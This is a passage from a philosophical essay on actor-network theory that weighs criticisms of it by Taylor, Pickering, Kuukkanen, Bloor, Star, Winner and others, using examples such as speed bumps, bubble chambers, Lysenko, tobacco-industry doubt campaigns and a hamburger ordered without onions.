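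Whether it is a cost for drivers to lose their concern for students depends partly on how they behave beyond the speed bump. A considerate driver and a driver who cares only about the suspension both slow down at the bump, but fifty metres further on, the first still looks out for students and the second speeds up. They may also behave differently in a borrowed car. An actor-network theorist could discover this cost by following the cars. The concrete belt at St Brieuc had the same weakness as the speed bump. Once the fishermen got past it, the young scallops' safety depended on whether the fishermen cared about restocking the bay.

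If the university put bumps on every road, every driver would slow down everywhere. Students crossing the road would lose nothing and would probably be safer. A driver might still resent being managed when she would have responded to a request, and the university might have wanted its members to be considerate people and not just slow drivers. These are real complaints, but they come from people who value acting for a particular reason. An analyst can report that such people exist, but has to share their value or argue for it to say that they are right.

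It is also a factual question whether the bump replaced the driver's concern for students or gave her another reason to do what she was doing anyway. Measuring speeds can't settle this. Someone would have to ask her, or watch what she does where there are no bumps.

Dorrestijn thinks Latour, and later the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, were wrong to treat the influence of things on conduct as an answer in ethics, when it is the problem that ethics is about. This seems right about the speed bump, because its success shows that a university can slow cars this way, but not whether it should. Dorrestijn also reports Kroes's worry that if things share in morality, we may have to blame them too. But when a speed bump delays an ambulance, people blame whoever had it built.

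### Motives in a thin vocabulary

Taylor (1997), in *What's (not) in the mind of scientific agents?*, argues that actor-network accounts reduce everything to a "lowest common denominator" and so dull the analysis of human purposes and imagination. In these accounts, to act is to resist, which scallops and machines can do as well as scientists. The scientists want to gather more resources and allies than their rivals, but they seem to think about little else. Taylor compares this to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain conduct with as little reference to the mind as possible. He imagines an American football coach who tells his players to move the ball upfield against resistance and think about nothing else. A team that never anticipated anyone's next move would fail to score against most opponents.

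People can often foresee the cost of translation, which matters for judging it. Three biologists about to ally themselves with a fishing port can decide how much biology they are willing to give up. If they later knowingly give up more, they have acted differently from biologists who drifted into campaigning without noticing. An account that mentions only the growth of the alliances will make the two cases look the same.

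When Taylor put the charge of behaviourism to Latour in 1993, Latour answered that the minimal psychology was only a method. By assuming very little about what people think, the analyst lets them show what they see as resources and whom they see as allies. Taylor wasn't satisfied, since the method still affects how readers think about people.

Callon's descriptions are richer than this criticism suggests. His researchers prepare for an objection before anyone raises it. When their colleagues insist on credit for earlier work, one researcher shows what he thinks of them by remarking that tongues loosen once the work has been done. But Taylor's complaint is mainly about explanation, and Callon explains the researchers' actions with the same few operations he uses for everything else in the story.

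Waelbers and Dorstewitz (2014), in *Ethics in Actor Networks*, make a similar complaint on ethical grounds. They think ANT helps scholars see how many social, technical and environmental factors are at work in a case. But they object that its users describe people and things in one "behaviorist (third person) vocabulary", which doesn't give due recognition to the intelligence, sympathy and reflection that go into responsible choices. A driver approaching the speed bump, for example, has to decide whether to slow down, and she can't learn whether she ought to from an observer's record of what other cars did. Waelbers and Dorstewitz propose enriching ANT with Charles Darwin's ethics and John Dewey's pragmatism. Both men treated morality as part of nature, so the analyst can recognise human reflection without placing people outside nature.

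### What the rule of symmetry allows

Callon can reply that symmetry is a rule about words. He says that an observer may choose among infinitely many vocabularies, and that a story told in terms of translation is no more and no less valid than any other. So one could tell the scallop story twice, once in his terms and once in terms of promises and excuses, without contradiction. This is a good answer to the objection that ANT implies fishermen have no purposes. But Callon requires the vocabulary to cover both nature and society. "Promise" and "excuse" apply only to people, so they don't qualify. The second story, which would contain the judgement, therefore wouldn't be an actor-network account.

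Callon can also reply that the observer should discover differences between people and things through the study, not assume them. His rule of free association requires the observer to give up all prior distinctions between natural and social events and to treat any such division as a result. Someone who began this way could easily discover that fishermen answer accusations and larvae don't. But his rule of generalised symmetry still requires a single vocabulary for both, which prevents the observer from using that difference. Callon reports at the end of his study that he applied the same terms to everyone "without discrimination".

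A more promising reply is that analysts can record what people say they want. Callon could report the three researchers' stated aims from the project's articles, reports and accounts of meetings, and from about twenty interviews that he and his colleagues conducted. An actor-network theorist can therefore compare what the researchers later did with what they had said. This answers the claim that ANT leaves the analyst with no purposes at all. But people revise their purposes, and a baseline that changes with each revision is of little use for this comparison.

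### Pickering's mangle

Andrew Pickering, the sociologist who edited the 1992 "chicken" papers, agrees with Callon and Latour that things act. Physicists build a particle detector, for example, but they don't decide what tracks will appear in it. In *The Mangle of Practice*, however, Pickering (1993) disagrees with them about intentions. People set goals for the future and try to achieve them, and he sees no reason to think that televisions or DNA molecules do the same.

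Pickering suspects that nobody can keep up the symmetry between people and things. One could credit things with intentions, as Malcolm Ashmore tried to do with a catflap, or deny that people have them, which is how Pickering reads some of Law's work. He calls Ashmore's attempt brave and amusing but isn't persuaded by it. He adds that Latour's own discussion of translating interests seems to apply only when people with intentions act on other people with intentions. If he is right, actor-network theorists already rely on purposes when they use their central term, because translation means restating somebody's aims, and larvae have none.

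Pickering calls his alternative the mangle, after the old device for squeezing water out of washing. Somebody pursues a goal and meets a resistance, which Pickering defines as a block on the path to that goal. The person then accommodates by changing the apparatus, the theory, the goal or the way the work is organised, and tries again. Nobody knows beforehand where the resistances will be. Pickering thinks this also avoids Collins and Yearley's dilemma about expertise, since a sociologist who follows the work as it happens doesn't need the explanations scientists produce afterwards.

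Pickering puts purposes back into the account, but he doesn't think they stay fixed. His main example is the physicist Donald Glaser, who invented the bubble chamber. In the early 1950s physicists were struggling to collect data on rare particles that they called strange. They used cloud chambers, tanks of vapour in which passing particles leave visible tracks. Glaser wanted a detector filled with something denser, so that more particles would interact. After several failures, he found in 1952 that a superheated liquid worked.

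Glaser also wanted to keep studying the cosmic rays that reach the Earth naturally. Big accelerators were about to produce strange particles in large numbers, but he didn't want to join "an army of people" at a machine. He later said that he had hoped to save cosmic-ray physics and work in peace. Cosmic rays arrive unpredictably, so he needed another detector to trigger the chamber when one came. Every arrangement he tried failed. He concluded that the tracks disappeared before the chamber could expand, and moved to accelerators, where the particles arrive on schedule.

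Glaser tried to keep his work small. While Luis Alvarez was building a large liquid hydrogen chamber at Berkeley, a project that eventually received $2.5 million from the Atomic Energy Commission, Glaser chose xenon, which is much denser, so that he could use a smaller chamber. But his group grew too. He had developed the first chambers over more than two years with one graduate student and $2,000. The xenon project employed nine people and spent about $25,000 on salaries and roughly the same on equipment. In 1960 he joined the hydrogen group at Berkeley, and soon afterwards he left physics for molecular biology, largely because he disliked working in a big team.

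Whether Glaser's agenda improved or he lost it depends on which of his purposes we choose as the baseline. He got his denser detector and a Nobel Prize, but he gave up on saving cosmic-ray physics, and whether he kept his small group depends on whether nine people count as small. It would help to know which of these purposes he wanted for the sake of the others. If he cared about cosmic rays mainly as a source of strange particles, moving to accelerators was just a better method, but if he cared about them as a way of life, it was a defeat.

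The record is still useful, because a later change of mind doesn't alter what somebody wanted at the time. It also shows that Glaser's changes differed in kind. He gave up cosmic rays for a reason he would probably have accepted at the start, since a chamber that missed their tracks was useless for studying them. But he came to run a team of nine without ever deciding to. Pickering says that Glaser had no closed definition of small science and had to find out as he went along how much he would tolerate. We can't tell from so vague a purpose when he had violated it, though his departure from physics suggests that by 1960 or so he thought the work had moved too far from it.

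Alvarez is a harder case for anyone who wants to use recorded purposes as a baseline. He set out to do physics on a large scale and succeeded, but he too came to find the organisation of the work intolerable. By 1967 he was spending nearly all his time on other projects, mainly studying cosmic rays with balloons. Comparing the outcome with his stated aim would show complete success and miss his later view that the aim had been a bad one to live with.

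Relying on recorded purposes also favours people who leave records. Glaser gave interviews, and the three researchers at St Brieuc published papers. The fishermen who raided the reserve acted, in Callon's words, "without a word". We know what their delegates had agreed to and what the researchers thought the fishermen wanted, but Callon's account contains no statement from the raiders about their aims.

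## Neutrality about truth and the difference between winning and being right

A field can keep to its original purpose, break no promises and still be wrong about the world. If its members persuade a ministry to spend money on a danger that doesn't exist, the money is wasted even if they stayed loyal to the founders' aims. Anyone judging the field will want to know whether its allies joined because it was right or for some other reason. Latour thought that while scientists are still arguing, analysts shouldn't say the allies joined because the field was right, and that even after the argument ends, they shouldn't explain its outcome that way.

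### The third rule of method

In *Science in Action*, Latour's (1987) third rule of method is that nature cannot be used to explain how scientists settled a dispute, because they have an agreed picture of nature only once the dispute is over. This reverses the usual explanation, that scientists came to agree because nature turned out to be a certain way. In his fourth rule, which Bouterse quotes alongside the third, Latour treats society the same way.

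Latour's main reason is that both sides in a dispute claim that nature supports them. The endocrinologists Andrew Schally and Roger Guillemin each announced the structure of a hormone that triggers the release of growth hormone. They gave different sequences of amino acids, and each said that his was the molecule's actual structure. Telling a bystander to side with nature would not have helped, because no one could say which of them nature had supported until their colleagues had accepted Guillemin's sequence and dismissed Schally's. Latour compares nature to Queen Elizabeth II, who read out the government's speech in the same tone whichever party had won the election.

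Latour also wanted to avoid using later knowledge to explain the past. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which physicists eventually decided did not exist. Whether N-rays existed was the point in dispute, so nobody at the time could use the answer to settle it, and today's physics is partly the result of settling such disputes. Latour therefore avoids saying that Blondlot failed because there were no N-rays. He calls this kind of explanation Whig history, the usual name for history in which the winners were right all along.

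Latour gives another, weaker reason for the rule. He writes that if nature is enough to settle disputes, people who study scientists' allies and resources are studying trifles, and "the whole book is in jeopardy". This gives him a reason to hope the rule is correct, but it isn't evidence for the rule.

The rule of neutrality about truth applies only to open disputes. Once scientists have stopped arguing, Latour says, the analyst should be as much of a realist as they are, because disputing a settled fact takes more resources than an ordinary citizen has. Latour can therefore say that Blondlot was wrong about N-rays, but he can't use this to explain why physicists gave up on them.

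Bloor noticed that Latour changes his subject partway through the rule, from "Nature's representation", meaning the agreed picture, to "Nature". The picture does come after the settlement, but it doesn't follow that nature does. Bouterse thinks Latour made the change deliberately, because Latour holds that nature itself has a history, as well as our pictures of it. The argument fails without that claim. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood secretly removed a prism from Blondlot's apparatus, and the experimenters went on reporting the same readings. The absence of N-rays could help to explain why other physicists couldn't find them, even though nobody could yet cite that absence as a fact.

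### Success, failure and Lysenko

If the analyst leaves truth out, a field that won its allies by being right will look much like one that won them by flattery, because both will have gained funds and instruments. The philosopher Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen, in *Demystification of early Latour*, quotes Latour's advice to look for a growing network behind every success in science and a punctured one behind every failure. Kuukkanen objects that this restates the success without explaining it, since having institutions, funding and publicity is part of what people mean by successful science.

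The historian of science John Schuster (1989) had been blunter, calling Latour's approach "vacuous, tautological and Whiggish". He thought historians could use it meaningfully only by mixing in ideas they already had. The charge of Whiggishness can be defended, even though Latour opposed Whig history. If network strength alone explains who wins, it is also the only measure available for judging the sides, and by that measure the winner was always better.

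Kuukkanen's test case is Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics. Lysenko had about as strong a network as any scientist could want. His theory was official doctrine from the mid-1930s, and he had Stalin's support and large areas of farmland for experiments. Between 1950 and 1955, nearly every issue of the journal *Agrobiologia* carried reports of one species turning into another, such as wheat into rye or firs into pines. Yet his biology collapsed in the mid-1960s. Kuukkanen argues that Stalin's death can't explain this, because Nikita Khrushchev continued to support Lysenko.

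This rules out less than Kuukkanen thinks. A historian could still explain the collapse of Lysenkoism by the loss of a patron, since Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964 and Lysenko lost his institute the next year. But that leaves open why the new leaders didn't want Lysenko, and it would be strange to explain that without mentioning that he was wrong to claim wheat could turn into rye.

Latour replies that things resist false claims. He defines reality as whatever resists "trials of strength", the attempts that opponents make to break a claim. On this account, Lysenko failed to enrol the wheat. Kuukkanen accepts this as a partial answer, but asks what was wrong with Lysenko's dealings with wheat. The natural answer is that Lysenko was mistaken about heredity. By 1999 Latour had partly accepted such answers. He allowed people to say that Pasteur was right and Pouchet wrong, provided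 they also spelled out the institutions that keep the two men's standing unequal. Kuukkanen adds that microbes also help to keep it unequal. He doesn't claim that success proves a theory true, since scientists have abandoned many successful theories.

The reply also undermines Latour's neutrality about truth. Gal (2002), in *Constructivism for Philosophers (Be it a Remark on Realism)*, points out that Pasteur's whole case was that germs caused what he saw in his flasks. An analyst who gives germs a share in Pasteur's success has agreed with Pasteur against Pouchet. Gal concludes that Latour can treat people and things alike only by giving up the older symmetry between truth and error.

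The strength of the reply depends on how soon the things get a chance to resist. Lysenko's crops tested his claims every season, and he still kept his influence for thirty years. The dispute over solar neutrinos, which Latour used as an example of an open controversy in 1987, took about as long to settle. Raymond Davis had been counting neutrinos, very light particles from the sun, and kept finding far fewer than theorists predicted. The theorists blamed his experiment, and he could blame their model of the sun. In 2001 and 2002, physicists at an observatory in Sudbury, Canada, showed that neutrinos change type on the way to Earth. Davis's detector had picked up only one type, so both he and the theorists had been roughly right. An analyst in 1987 was wise not to take sides, but a historian today can't explain Davis's low counts without mentioning that neutrinos change type.

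### Two volcanoes

A hypothetical island has a volcano at each end. Geologists in the north warn that one side of their volcano could slide into the sea and send a giant wave over the coastal towns. Geologists in the south give the same warning about theirs. The two groups have equal budgets, the same instruments, and equally loyal ministers and insurers. Neither slope has ever moved. The northern slope rests on weak rock and has a one in ten thousand chance of collapsing in any year, while the southern slope is sound.

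The chance that the northern slope collapses within fifty years is about one in two hundred, so both groups of geologists will almost certainly retire before anyone sees a difference between them. The southern volcano won't resist the false claim about it, because the southern geologists said it would stand still in nearly every year, and it will. The northern group may even lose its only chance of a trial if it succeeds, because a slope that engineers have made safe won't collapse.

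Before any collapse, an actor-network theorist could find out how each of the two groups won over its minister, what it dropped from its warnings to keep the insurers happy, and who had seen its data. She still wouldn't know which town to evacuate. If the evidence were the same on both sides, no geologist would know either, so it would be unfair to blame ANT. Geologists, pandemic planners and AI risk forecasters all sometimes face this kind of ignorance.

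Suppose instead that the southern geologists took the strength of their rock from the wrong table. Any competent colleague who reread the calculation would notice, but nobody has, because everyone in the south likes the result. A geologist from elsewhere could establish today that the southern warning has no support. But an analyst who follows Latour finds no controversy among the scientists, so she treats the warning as settled. If the outside geologist speaks up, a controversy begins and the analyst becomes neutral between the two sides, so in neither case can she say that the southern geologists used the wrong table.

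A defender of ANT might object that the networks aren't equal, because ANT counts things as participants and the northern network includes weak rock. That is true, but to record this difference the analyst has to know which rock is weak, which raises Collins and Yearley's question about expertise again.

More usefully, an actor-network theorist is well placed to discover that nobody has checked the southern calculation. Claims that rivals have tried hard to refute are generally safer to rely on than claims that only friends have read, so a town council could reasonably use the lack of checking to decide which calculation to check first. But the council would be assuming that hostile checking tends to remove errors, which is a belief about how people get closer to the truth. An analyst who wants to remain neutral about truth can report that the calculation is unchecked but can't say why that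 matters.

### Bloor against Latour

In "Anti-Latour" (1999), Bloor complained that Latour had misrepresented SSK as an attempt to explain nature by society, when it is an attempt to explain people's beliefs about nature. Kuukkanen notes that Bloor explicitly says both social and non-social causes help produce knowledge, and that Bloor thinks the analyst can tell them apart.

One of Bloor's examples was the dispute between the physicists Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft over whether electric charge comes in equal units. Millikan said it does, and he was right. We can suppose that electrons helped cause his belief, but in Ehrenhaft's laboratory they also helped cause the opposite belief. Something present on both sides can't explain why the two men differed, so for the sociologist the electron "drops out of the story".

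Bouterse recounts that Latour, answering Bloor, joked that the only use of things in Bloor's sociology is to prove that the sociologist isn't an idealist, someone who thinks that only minds and ideas exist. Gal describes the more serious complaint behind the joke, which is that writers in the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK) give people every active role in making knowledge and leave nature at best the passive role of getting in the way.

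Latour's joke is fair, because in Bloor's example the sociologist could leave out the electron without changing a line. Bloor is right that a cause common to both sides can't explain a difference between them. But Millikan mostly watched drops of oil, while Ehrenhaft worked with much smaller particles of metal, and this difference may well have contributed to their disagreement. An actor-network theorist could discover this by following the droplets, but Bloor's argument gives a sociologist no reason to examine them.

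Bloor's approach handles the island case no better than Latour's. He looks for the causes of differences in belief, but the two groups of geologists believe the same kind of thing for the same kinds of reason, so he would find nothing to explain. His account would omit the only difference that matters to people living on the coast, which is that one slope might fall on them. Collins would omit it too, because he excludes the volcanoes on principle. The objection from truth therefore applies to both sides of the 1992 dispute. They disagreed about whether the analyst may say what things do, but agreed that the analyst shouldn't use the truth of a scientific claim to explain why people accepted it.

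Gal defends this shared rule much as Collins did, by arguing that a historian who believes in relativity because Einstein convinced other physicists can't then explain Einstein's success by saying he was right. Gal adds that the rule doesn't prevent anyone from criticising science on moral, political or financial grounds. This is a good defence of SSK as a way of explaining beliefs. But a council deciding whether to evacuate a town mainly needs to know whether the geologists are right, which is not a moral or political question, or a question about why people believe them.

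### Tobacco

The wrong table on the island was an honest mistake, but tobacco companies paid to keep a dispute going. In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer. In December 1953 the heads of most of the large American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. The next month they ran an advertisement in more than four hundred newspapers, promising to support research into smoking and health. They set up a committee that paid for studies, many on other possible causes of disease. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product".

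An analyst who followed the third rule in 1955 would have stayed neutral about whether smoking causes cancer, because scientists were still arguing about it. But tobacco companies were funding part of the dispute. If analysts stay neutral for as long as a dispute lasts, anyone who can pay to prolong it can also keep them neutral.

ANT would still be an excellent way to study the campaign. A historian could follow the money from the hotel to the public relations firm, the grants and the newspapers. The companies' documents would show that they wanted doubt whatever the research found, so the historian could prove bad faith without taking a position on cancer.

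Arguing in bad faith is a different fault from being wrong. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in the late 1950s that the same genes might incline some people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He was a paid adviser to British tobacco manufacturers, but he seems to have been sincere. He was still wrong, and smokers who believed him were no safer than those who believed the advertisements. The worst thing about the industry's campaign was that people went on smoking and died, and nobody can blame the campaign for those deaths without accepting that cigarettes caused them.

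Latour could point out that his rule changes once a dispute is over. In 1964 the US Surgeon General issued a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and most specialists agreed. On this rule, the analyst could be a realist from then on. But the tobacco companies, with some scientists on their side, disputed the conclusion in public for decades. To say that the controversy among scientists had ended, the analyst has to decide that these scientists' objections no longer deserved an answer, which means judging the objections. The reply also doesn't help with the years before 1964. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so people who took up smoking while the experts argued were still dying from it long afterwards.

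### Captives of controversy

Neutrality may also fail in practice, because the people in a dispute can use a neutral study against their opponents. Scott, Richards and Martin (1990) made this argument in *Captives of Controversy*, based on their experience of studying disputes over the Australian Animal Health Laboratory, the fluoridation of drinking water, and vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. They were drawn into all three disputes. They concluded that this happens to analysts whatever their intentions, and that a symmetrical study usually helps the side with less scientific authority.

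Dentists who support fluoridation normally say that the science is on their side and that their opponents are ignorant or afraid. If a sociologist explains both groups' beliefs by the same kinds of cause, the dentists lose an advantage and their opponents gain some respectability. Opponents of an orthodoxy are therefore often more eager to talk to the researcher and hand over documents, while its defenders may be suspicious, so a plan to interview both sides equally can fail.

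Collins (1991) conceded in his reply that people take neutral work as support for the underdog, but he denied that this makes it pointless to try to be neutral. He thought an analyst known for trying has more legitimacy than a declared partisan. Scott and her colleagues answered that whether neutrality is possible was a question for research, as sociologists had made it in the natural sciences.

Collins's point is sound, since a judge whose verdict pleases one party hasn't necessarily taken that party's side. But a researcher who can predict that her method will help the less respected side can't treat that effect as an accident, and she should consider whether that side deserves the help.

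The side with less scientific standing may be powerful in other ways. Opponents of fluoridation had less scientific standing than the dentists, and usually less money and official support too. By the early 1960s the tobacco companies had much less scientific standing than the cancer researchers, but they were extremely rich. If Scott and her colleagues are right, a symmetrical study would have helped the companies, so someone who chooses symmetry out of sympathy for outsiders may end up helping an industry.

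Looking back on the debate in *Captivity and Commitment*, Martin observed that most science studies scholars he met were strongly committed to causes, methods or careers. They seldom admitted this in print, although they wrote a great deal about examining their own assumptions.

### Latour's second thoughts

In a lecture at Stanford in April 2003, later published as *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004), Latour asked whether his own field had given arguments to the wrong people. He was worried by a memo from Frank Luntz, a strategist for the US Republican Party. Luntz acknowledged that the scientific debate about global warming was "closing against us", and advised his side to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty.

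Latour admitted that he had spent years showing the lack of certainty in how scientists make facts. He had meant to free the public from claims it had accepted too early, but now he saw others using similar arguments against evidence "that could save our lives". He thought conspiracy theories were an absurd distortion of social critique, but he recognised his own side's arguments in them.

He took back less than these admissions suggest. He wrote that he was "not trying to reverse course" and would remain a constructivist. He confessed to having thought that the only effective way to criticise facts was to move away from them, towards the conditions that made them possible. He now wanted researchers to get closer to facts and treat them as "matters of concern", by studying everything that holds a fact together and why people care about it. He wanted such work to protect well-made facts and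 not just debunk them.

The lecture is more consistent with *Science in Action* than it might seem. Latour had said in 1987 that analysts should be realists about settled science, so if global warming was settled, he could call it a fact without breaking his rules. But Luntz had described the debate as still closing. An analyst who followed the third rule strictly would have had to stay neutral a little longer, which was what Luntz wanted.

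Latour avoids this problem by calling the controversy "artificially maintained". The memo gives him some support, since Luntz practically admits it. But campaigners don't always leave such memos. Without one, the analyst can call a controversy artificial only if she judges that the remaining doubts are too weak to sustain it, which requires her to examine the evidence about the climate. Calling global warming a matter of concern doesn't help her judge those doubts, because people can be very concerned about things that don't exist, such as N-rays.

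### Symmetry and "post-truth"

The social epistemologist Steve Fuller thinks Latour and most of his colleagues retreated from a bold version of symmetry after the "science wars" of the 1990s, when scientists and philosophers attacked their field. Fuller says he "kept the faith". He welcomes what others complain of as "post-truth", a condition in which people argue about the rules of debate as well as the facts and no longer let experts set those rules. He regards it as symmetry extended to everybody. "All perspectives are in principle equal", he writes, and which one prevails depends on who controls the rules. To illustrate, he lists pairs of terms that opposing sides use for the same thing, such as expert consensus and groupthink, or critical inquiry and trolling.

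Fuller replied in 2021 to William Lynch, a historian who had criticised his defence of post-truth. In his answer, *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?* (2022), Lynch blames symmetry itself. He thinks Latour's extended version flattens the difference between people who study society and the people they study, just as Fuller flattens the difference between experts and the public. He also thinks symmetry kept ideology critique, the study of whose interests a belief serves, out of the field. He argues that anyone who applies symmetry strictly must treat experts as either never mistaken or never correct. Collins took the first option by leaving outsiders no grounds to challenge a scientific consensus, and Fuller took the second.

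A sociologist can explain an expert's belief without endorsing or rejecting it, as Bloor did throughout his career. Lynch is more convincing when he describes what happens to people who try to use symmetry as a guide to action. They have to decide whether to take the expert's advice, and symmetry doesn't help them decide.

Fuller and Lynch concede more to each other than their tone suggests. Fuller grants that Lynch has understood his position correctly, and that it was never clear whether symmetry was a rule for studying science or for treating people. He accepts that opponents of the establishment pick convenient evidence just as the establishment does. Lynch grants that "fascism" can be a swear word in quarrels between elites, though he thinks the parallels with today's post-truth movements are real. He doubts that censoring false claims on social media works, and worries that it also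 suppresses reasonable alternatives. He agrees with Fuller that values shape science, and doesn't think its present organisation produces the best results.

Fuller and Lynch disagree about who benefits from post-truth. Fuller sees educated people using new technology to challenge a closed guild. Lynch replies that a few large companies have already written the rules of social media into their software. Citing the historian Naomi Oreskes, he adds that much of the apparent revolt against experts comes from other experts, mostly physicists working outside their own fields in alliance with businesses that oppose regulation. If so, it is misleading to describe the quarrel as one between experts and the people. Lynch also uses a 2022 criticism by Johan Söderberg, who objects that Fuller treats claims to knowledge as nothing more than monopolies that governments grant to guilds.

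Fuller's equality between perspectives has a limit. He says a perspective that gains control of the rules must at some point "prove itself against competitors" or go back to being one among many. This is close to Latour's trials of strength and, like them, works only when the tests come often. AIDS activists, for instance, persuaded researchers to loosen the strict protocols for drug trials. According to Lynch, the activists moved away from this position when the looser trials failed to find effective treatments quickly enough. The southern geologists on the island, however, might control the rules for fifty years without facing such a test.

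Lynch proposes supporting minority positions within science that could open up political choices. His example is Modern Monetary Theory, whose supporters hold that a government issuing its own currency is limited by what the economy can produce, not by its debts. The scientists who worked for the tobacco companies were also in a minority. Lynch can distinguish them by who paid them, but poorly funded minorities are often wrong too. He says he wants "potentially progressive research programs", and to identify one he has to judge whether its supporters are likely to be right.

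## Whether a description of a network can contain a verdict on it

Even someone who knew which scientists were right would have to decide whether their success was worth what other people lost because of it. A careful account of a network ought to help, since it could include everyone who lost something. Critics say actor-network theorists leave out many of these people because they follow the winners.

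The bias in actor-network studies is towards whoever does the enrolling, whether or not they win. Callon tells the story from the position of three researchers who ended up with empty collectors and a plundered reserve, and several other founding studies are also about projects that failed. The fishermen come into Callon's story because the researchers' plan needed them. Crews who fished the bay for something other than scallops, if there were any, have no part in it.

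### Onions at McDonald's

In an essay first published in 1990–91 and included in *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung*, a German collection of her work, the American sociologist Star (2017) describes ordering a hamburger without onions at McDonald's because raw onions make her ill, sometimes for hours. She waited three quarters of an hour while the staff served everyone around her immediately. Some months later she tried again at another branch and waited half an hour. After that she ordered what everybody else ordered and scraped the onions off with an extra plastic knife from the counter.

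An actor-network theorist would call McDonald's a very stable network of suppliers, kitchens, staff and customers. Star, who is allergic to onions, found that it wasn't stable for her. She had to wait for a hamburger without onions, and later she took to scraping them off herself, which nobody else noticed. Restaurants and airlines cater for vegetarians, heart patients and people who keep kosher because there are enough of them to matter as customers, but nobody caters for people with an onion allergy. She concludes that a network is stable only for those who belong to it, and that its public stability often causes private trouble for people who have to use it but don't fit.

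John Law described how McDonald's enrols its customers by sorting them into groups, guessing what each group wants and advertising to it. The company also asked customers about convenience, value, quality, cleanliness and service. A woman who scrapes off her onions may give ordinary answers to all of these questions, and one who has stopped eating there never receives the form. A sociologist who works from the company's files will therefore miss both of them. In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) points to the survey boxes marked "none of the above" or "etc.", which at least suggest where to start looking for such people.

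Adding more categories doesn't solve the problem. Star imagines a McDonald's with kosher kitchens, its own organic farms, meals on wheels and a free choice of every ingredient. She says she would then join a league for the protection of small family businesses and never go in again. The company would have lost her, despite meeting every need it knew about, because her reason for leaving fit none of its categories.

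Unseen work sometimes shows up in the managers' own figures as a puzzling result. In 1989 the economist Paul David discussed why productivity often fell when firms brought in expensive computers, and compared this with what had happened after electric motors arrived early in the century. Star saw no paradox, because people were doing a lot of extra, uncounted work to make the new systems run.

Latour wrote that an automatic door closer does its job well if one disregards the maintenance and the few people it discriminates against. Star replied that there is no analytical reason to disregard them. She thought it more interesting to ask who benefits from a mixture of people and machines than to celebrate the mixture. Latour, much like Law, answered such critics that treating people and things alike is only a rule of analysis. But his remark about the door closer did disregard differences in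 access.

Latour also gave a stricter answer in *A prologue in form of a dialog*, where a student asks a professor what to do about actors whom others have repressed or silenced. The professor says the student needs proof that they are there. "If they act, they leave some trace", and if they leave none the student should keep quiet. This is sensible, since an analyst could otherwise invent victims to suit the argument. Star can meet the demand with the long waits, the plastic knife and the heap of onions. But these traces were on her table, not at head office. The advice to follow the actors gives a researcher no reason to look there, and Star had a reason only because she had the allergy herself.

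We can know who bears a burden without knowing whether anything is wrong. Star mentions the red traffic light as a convention that nobody could now change. It is a nuisance for some colour-blind drivers, who have to go by the position of the lamp, yet few people would say that engineers should never have adopted it. Star also says that it would be silly, as things stand, for restaurants to label or ban onions. She has shown that the standard burdens her, but she doesn't claim that McDonald's has wronged her. To claim that, she would need a view about how much trouble a majority may leave to a minority.

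### Winner's complaint and Aibar's reply

Langdon Winner thought that students of technology should have views of this kind and argue for them. According to AcaWiki's summary of the published version of his 1991 address, *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, he praised the sociologists for bringing empirical rigour to the subject but complained that they hardly discuss how technical choices affect people once made. In his view, they study the "relevant" groups that shaped a technology, overlook others who have to live with it, and neglect causes that aren't social. He also thought that they in effect accept the status quo by setting aside moral questions.

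Winner was attacking social constructivists in general, although AcaWiki lists Latour and Woolgar among those he was answering. Only some of his criticisms apply to ANT. "Relevant social groups" is a term from the school of Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch, and the charge of neglecting causes that aren't social doesn't fit Callon, whom Collins and Yearley accused of the opposite. The complaint about overlooked people does apply to ANT, as Star's hamburger example shows, and so does the complaint about moral questions.

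Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, replied on behalf of the constructivists. In a note, he sets aside the symmetrical treatment of humans and nonhumans, so he defends ANT only where it agrees with the rest of the school. He admits that Winner was one of several authors who wanted these studies to deal more openly with their political implications, though they didn't agree on how to do it. He counts the philosopher Hans Radder among them, who had published "Normative Reflexions on Constructivist Approaches to Science and Technology" in 1992.

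Aibar's main reply is that the relativism is methodological. Constructivists refuse to explain a machine's success by its efficiency, because what counts as efficient depends on other things, such as what the user wants. The school's favourite example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, which was a fine machine for young men who wanted a thrill but a bad one for anyone who wanted safe transport. Constructivists also don't explain a machine's success by saying that it works, since people settle what "working" means along the way. It doesn't follow that all machines are equally good. Aibar says that anyone may still compare them for a particular goal, though not on purely technical grounds.

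Aibar is right that constructivists may judge, just as Bloor could explain a belief without having to endorse or reject it. But Aibar's position is less useful for judging a field whose agenda has changed, because he lets people compare technologies once they have a goal, and in such a field the goal has changed.

Winner asked for a "standpoint or core of moral concerns" from which to criticise how technology was developing. Aibar thought this was a mistake, because Winner either believed in a privileged theoretical position that works like a magic wand or thought that people in these disputes needed experts to explain their own morals to them. According to Aibar, disputes over technology usually set several kinds of rationality against one another, each with its own certainties, and nobody can stand outside them all. Weaker groups mostly know what they want, but they need tools and resources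 to press for it.

Aibar concludes that if people other than engineers already help to shape technologies, groups who have been shut out could do so too. They needn't wait for one decisive moment, because design goes on long after a product reaches its users. Closure is never final, and with enough work people can reopen a question that everyone thought was settled. He also thinks that values enter a technology from the first stages of design, not only when somebody uses it well or badly, but that the link between a machine and a value can change.

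Aibar leaves out the most ordinary kind of criticism, in which people condemn a dam from a standpoint with no special authority, give their reasons and listen to the answer. Even if no standpoint is privileged, some may be better than others. Aibar takes a standpoint himself when he observes that closure seldom comes from a democratic agreement and wants "better and more democratic" dealings between the parties. That standard is reasonable, but he didn't get it from studying how technologies become stable. His confidence that weaker groups know their own interests is also only partly justified. Smokers in 1955, for example, knew that they wanted to smoke, but most of them needed information about what smoking did to their lungs.

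Aibar concedes at the end that his colleagues paid too little attention to political and evaluative questions. He agrees with Winner that his colleagues would become irrelevant outside universities if this continued.

### Three tests of critique

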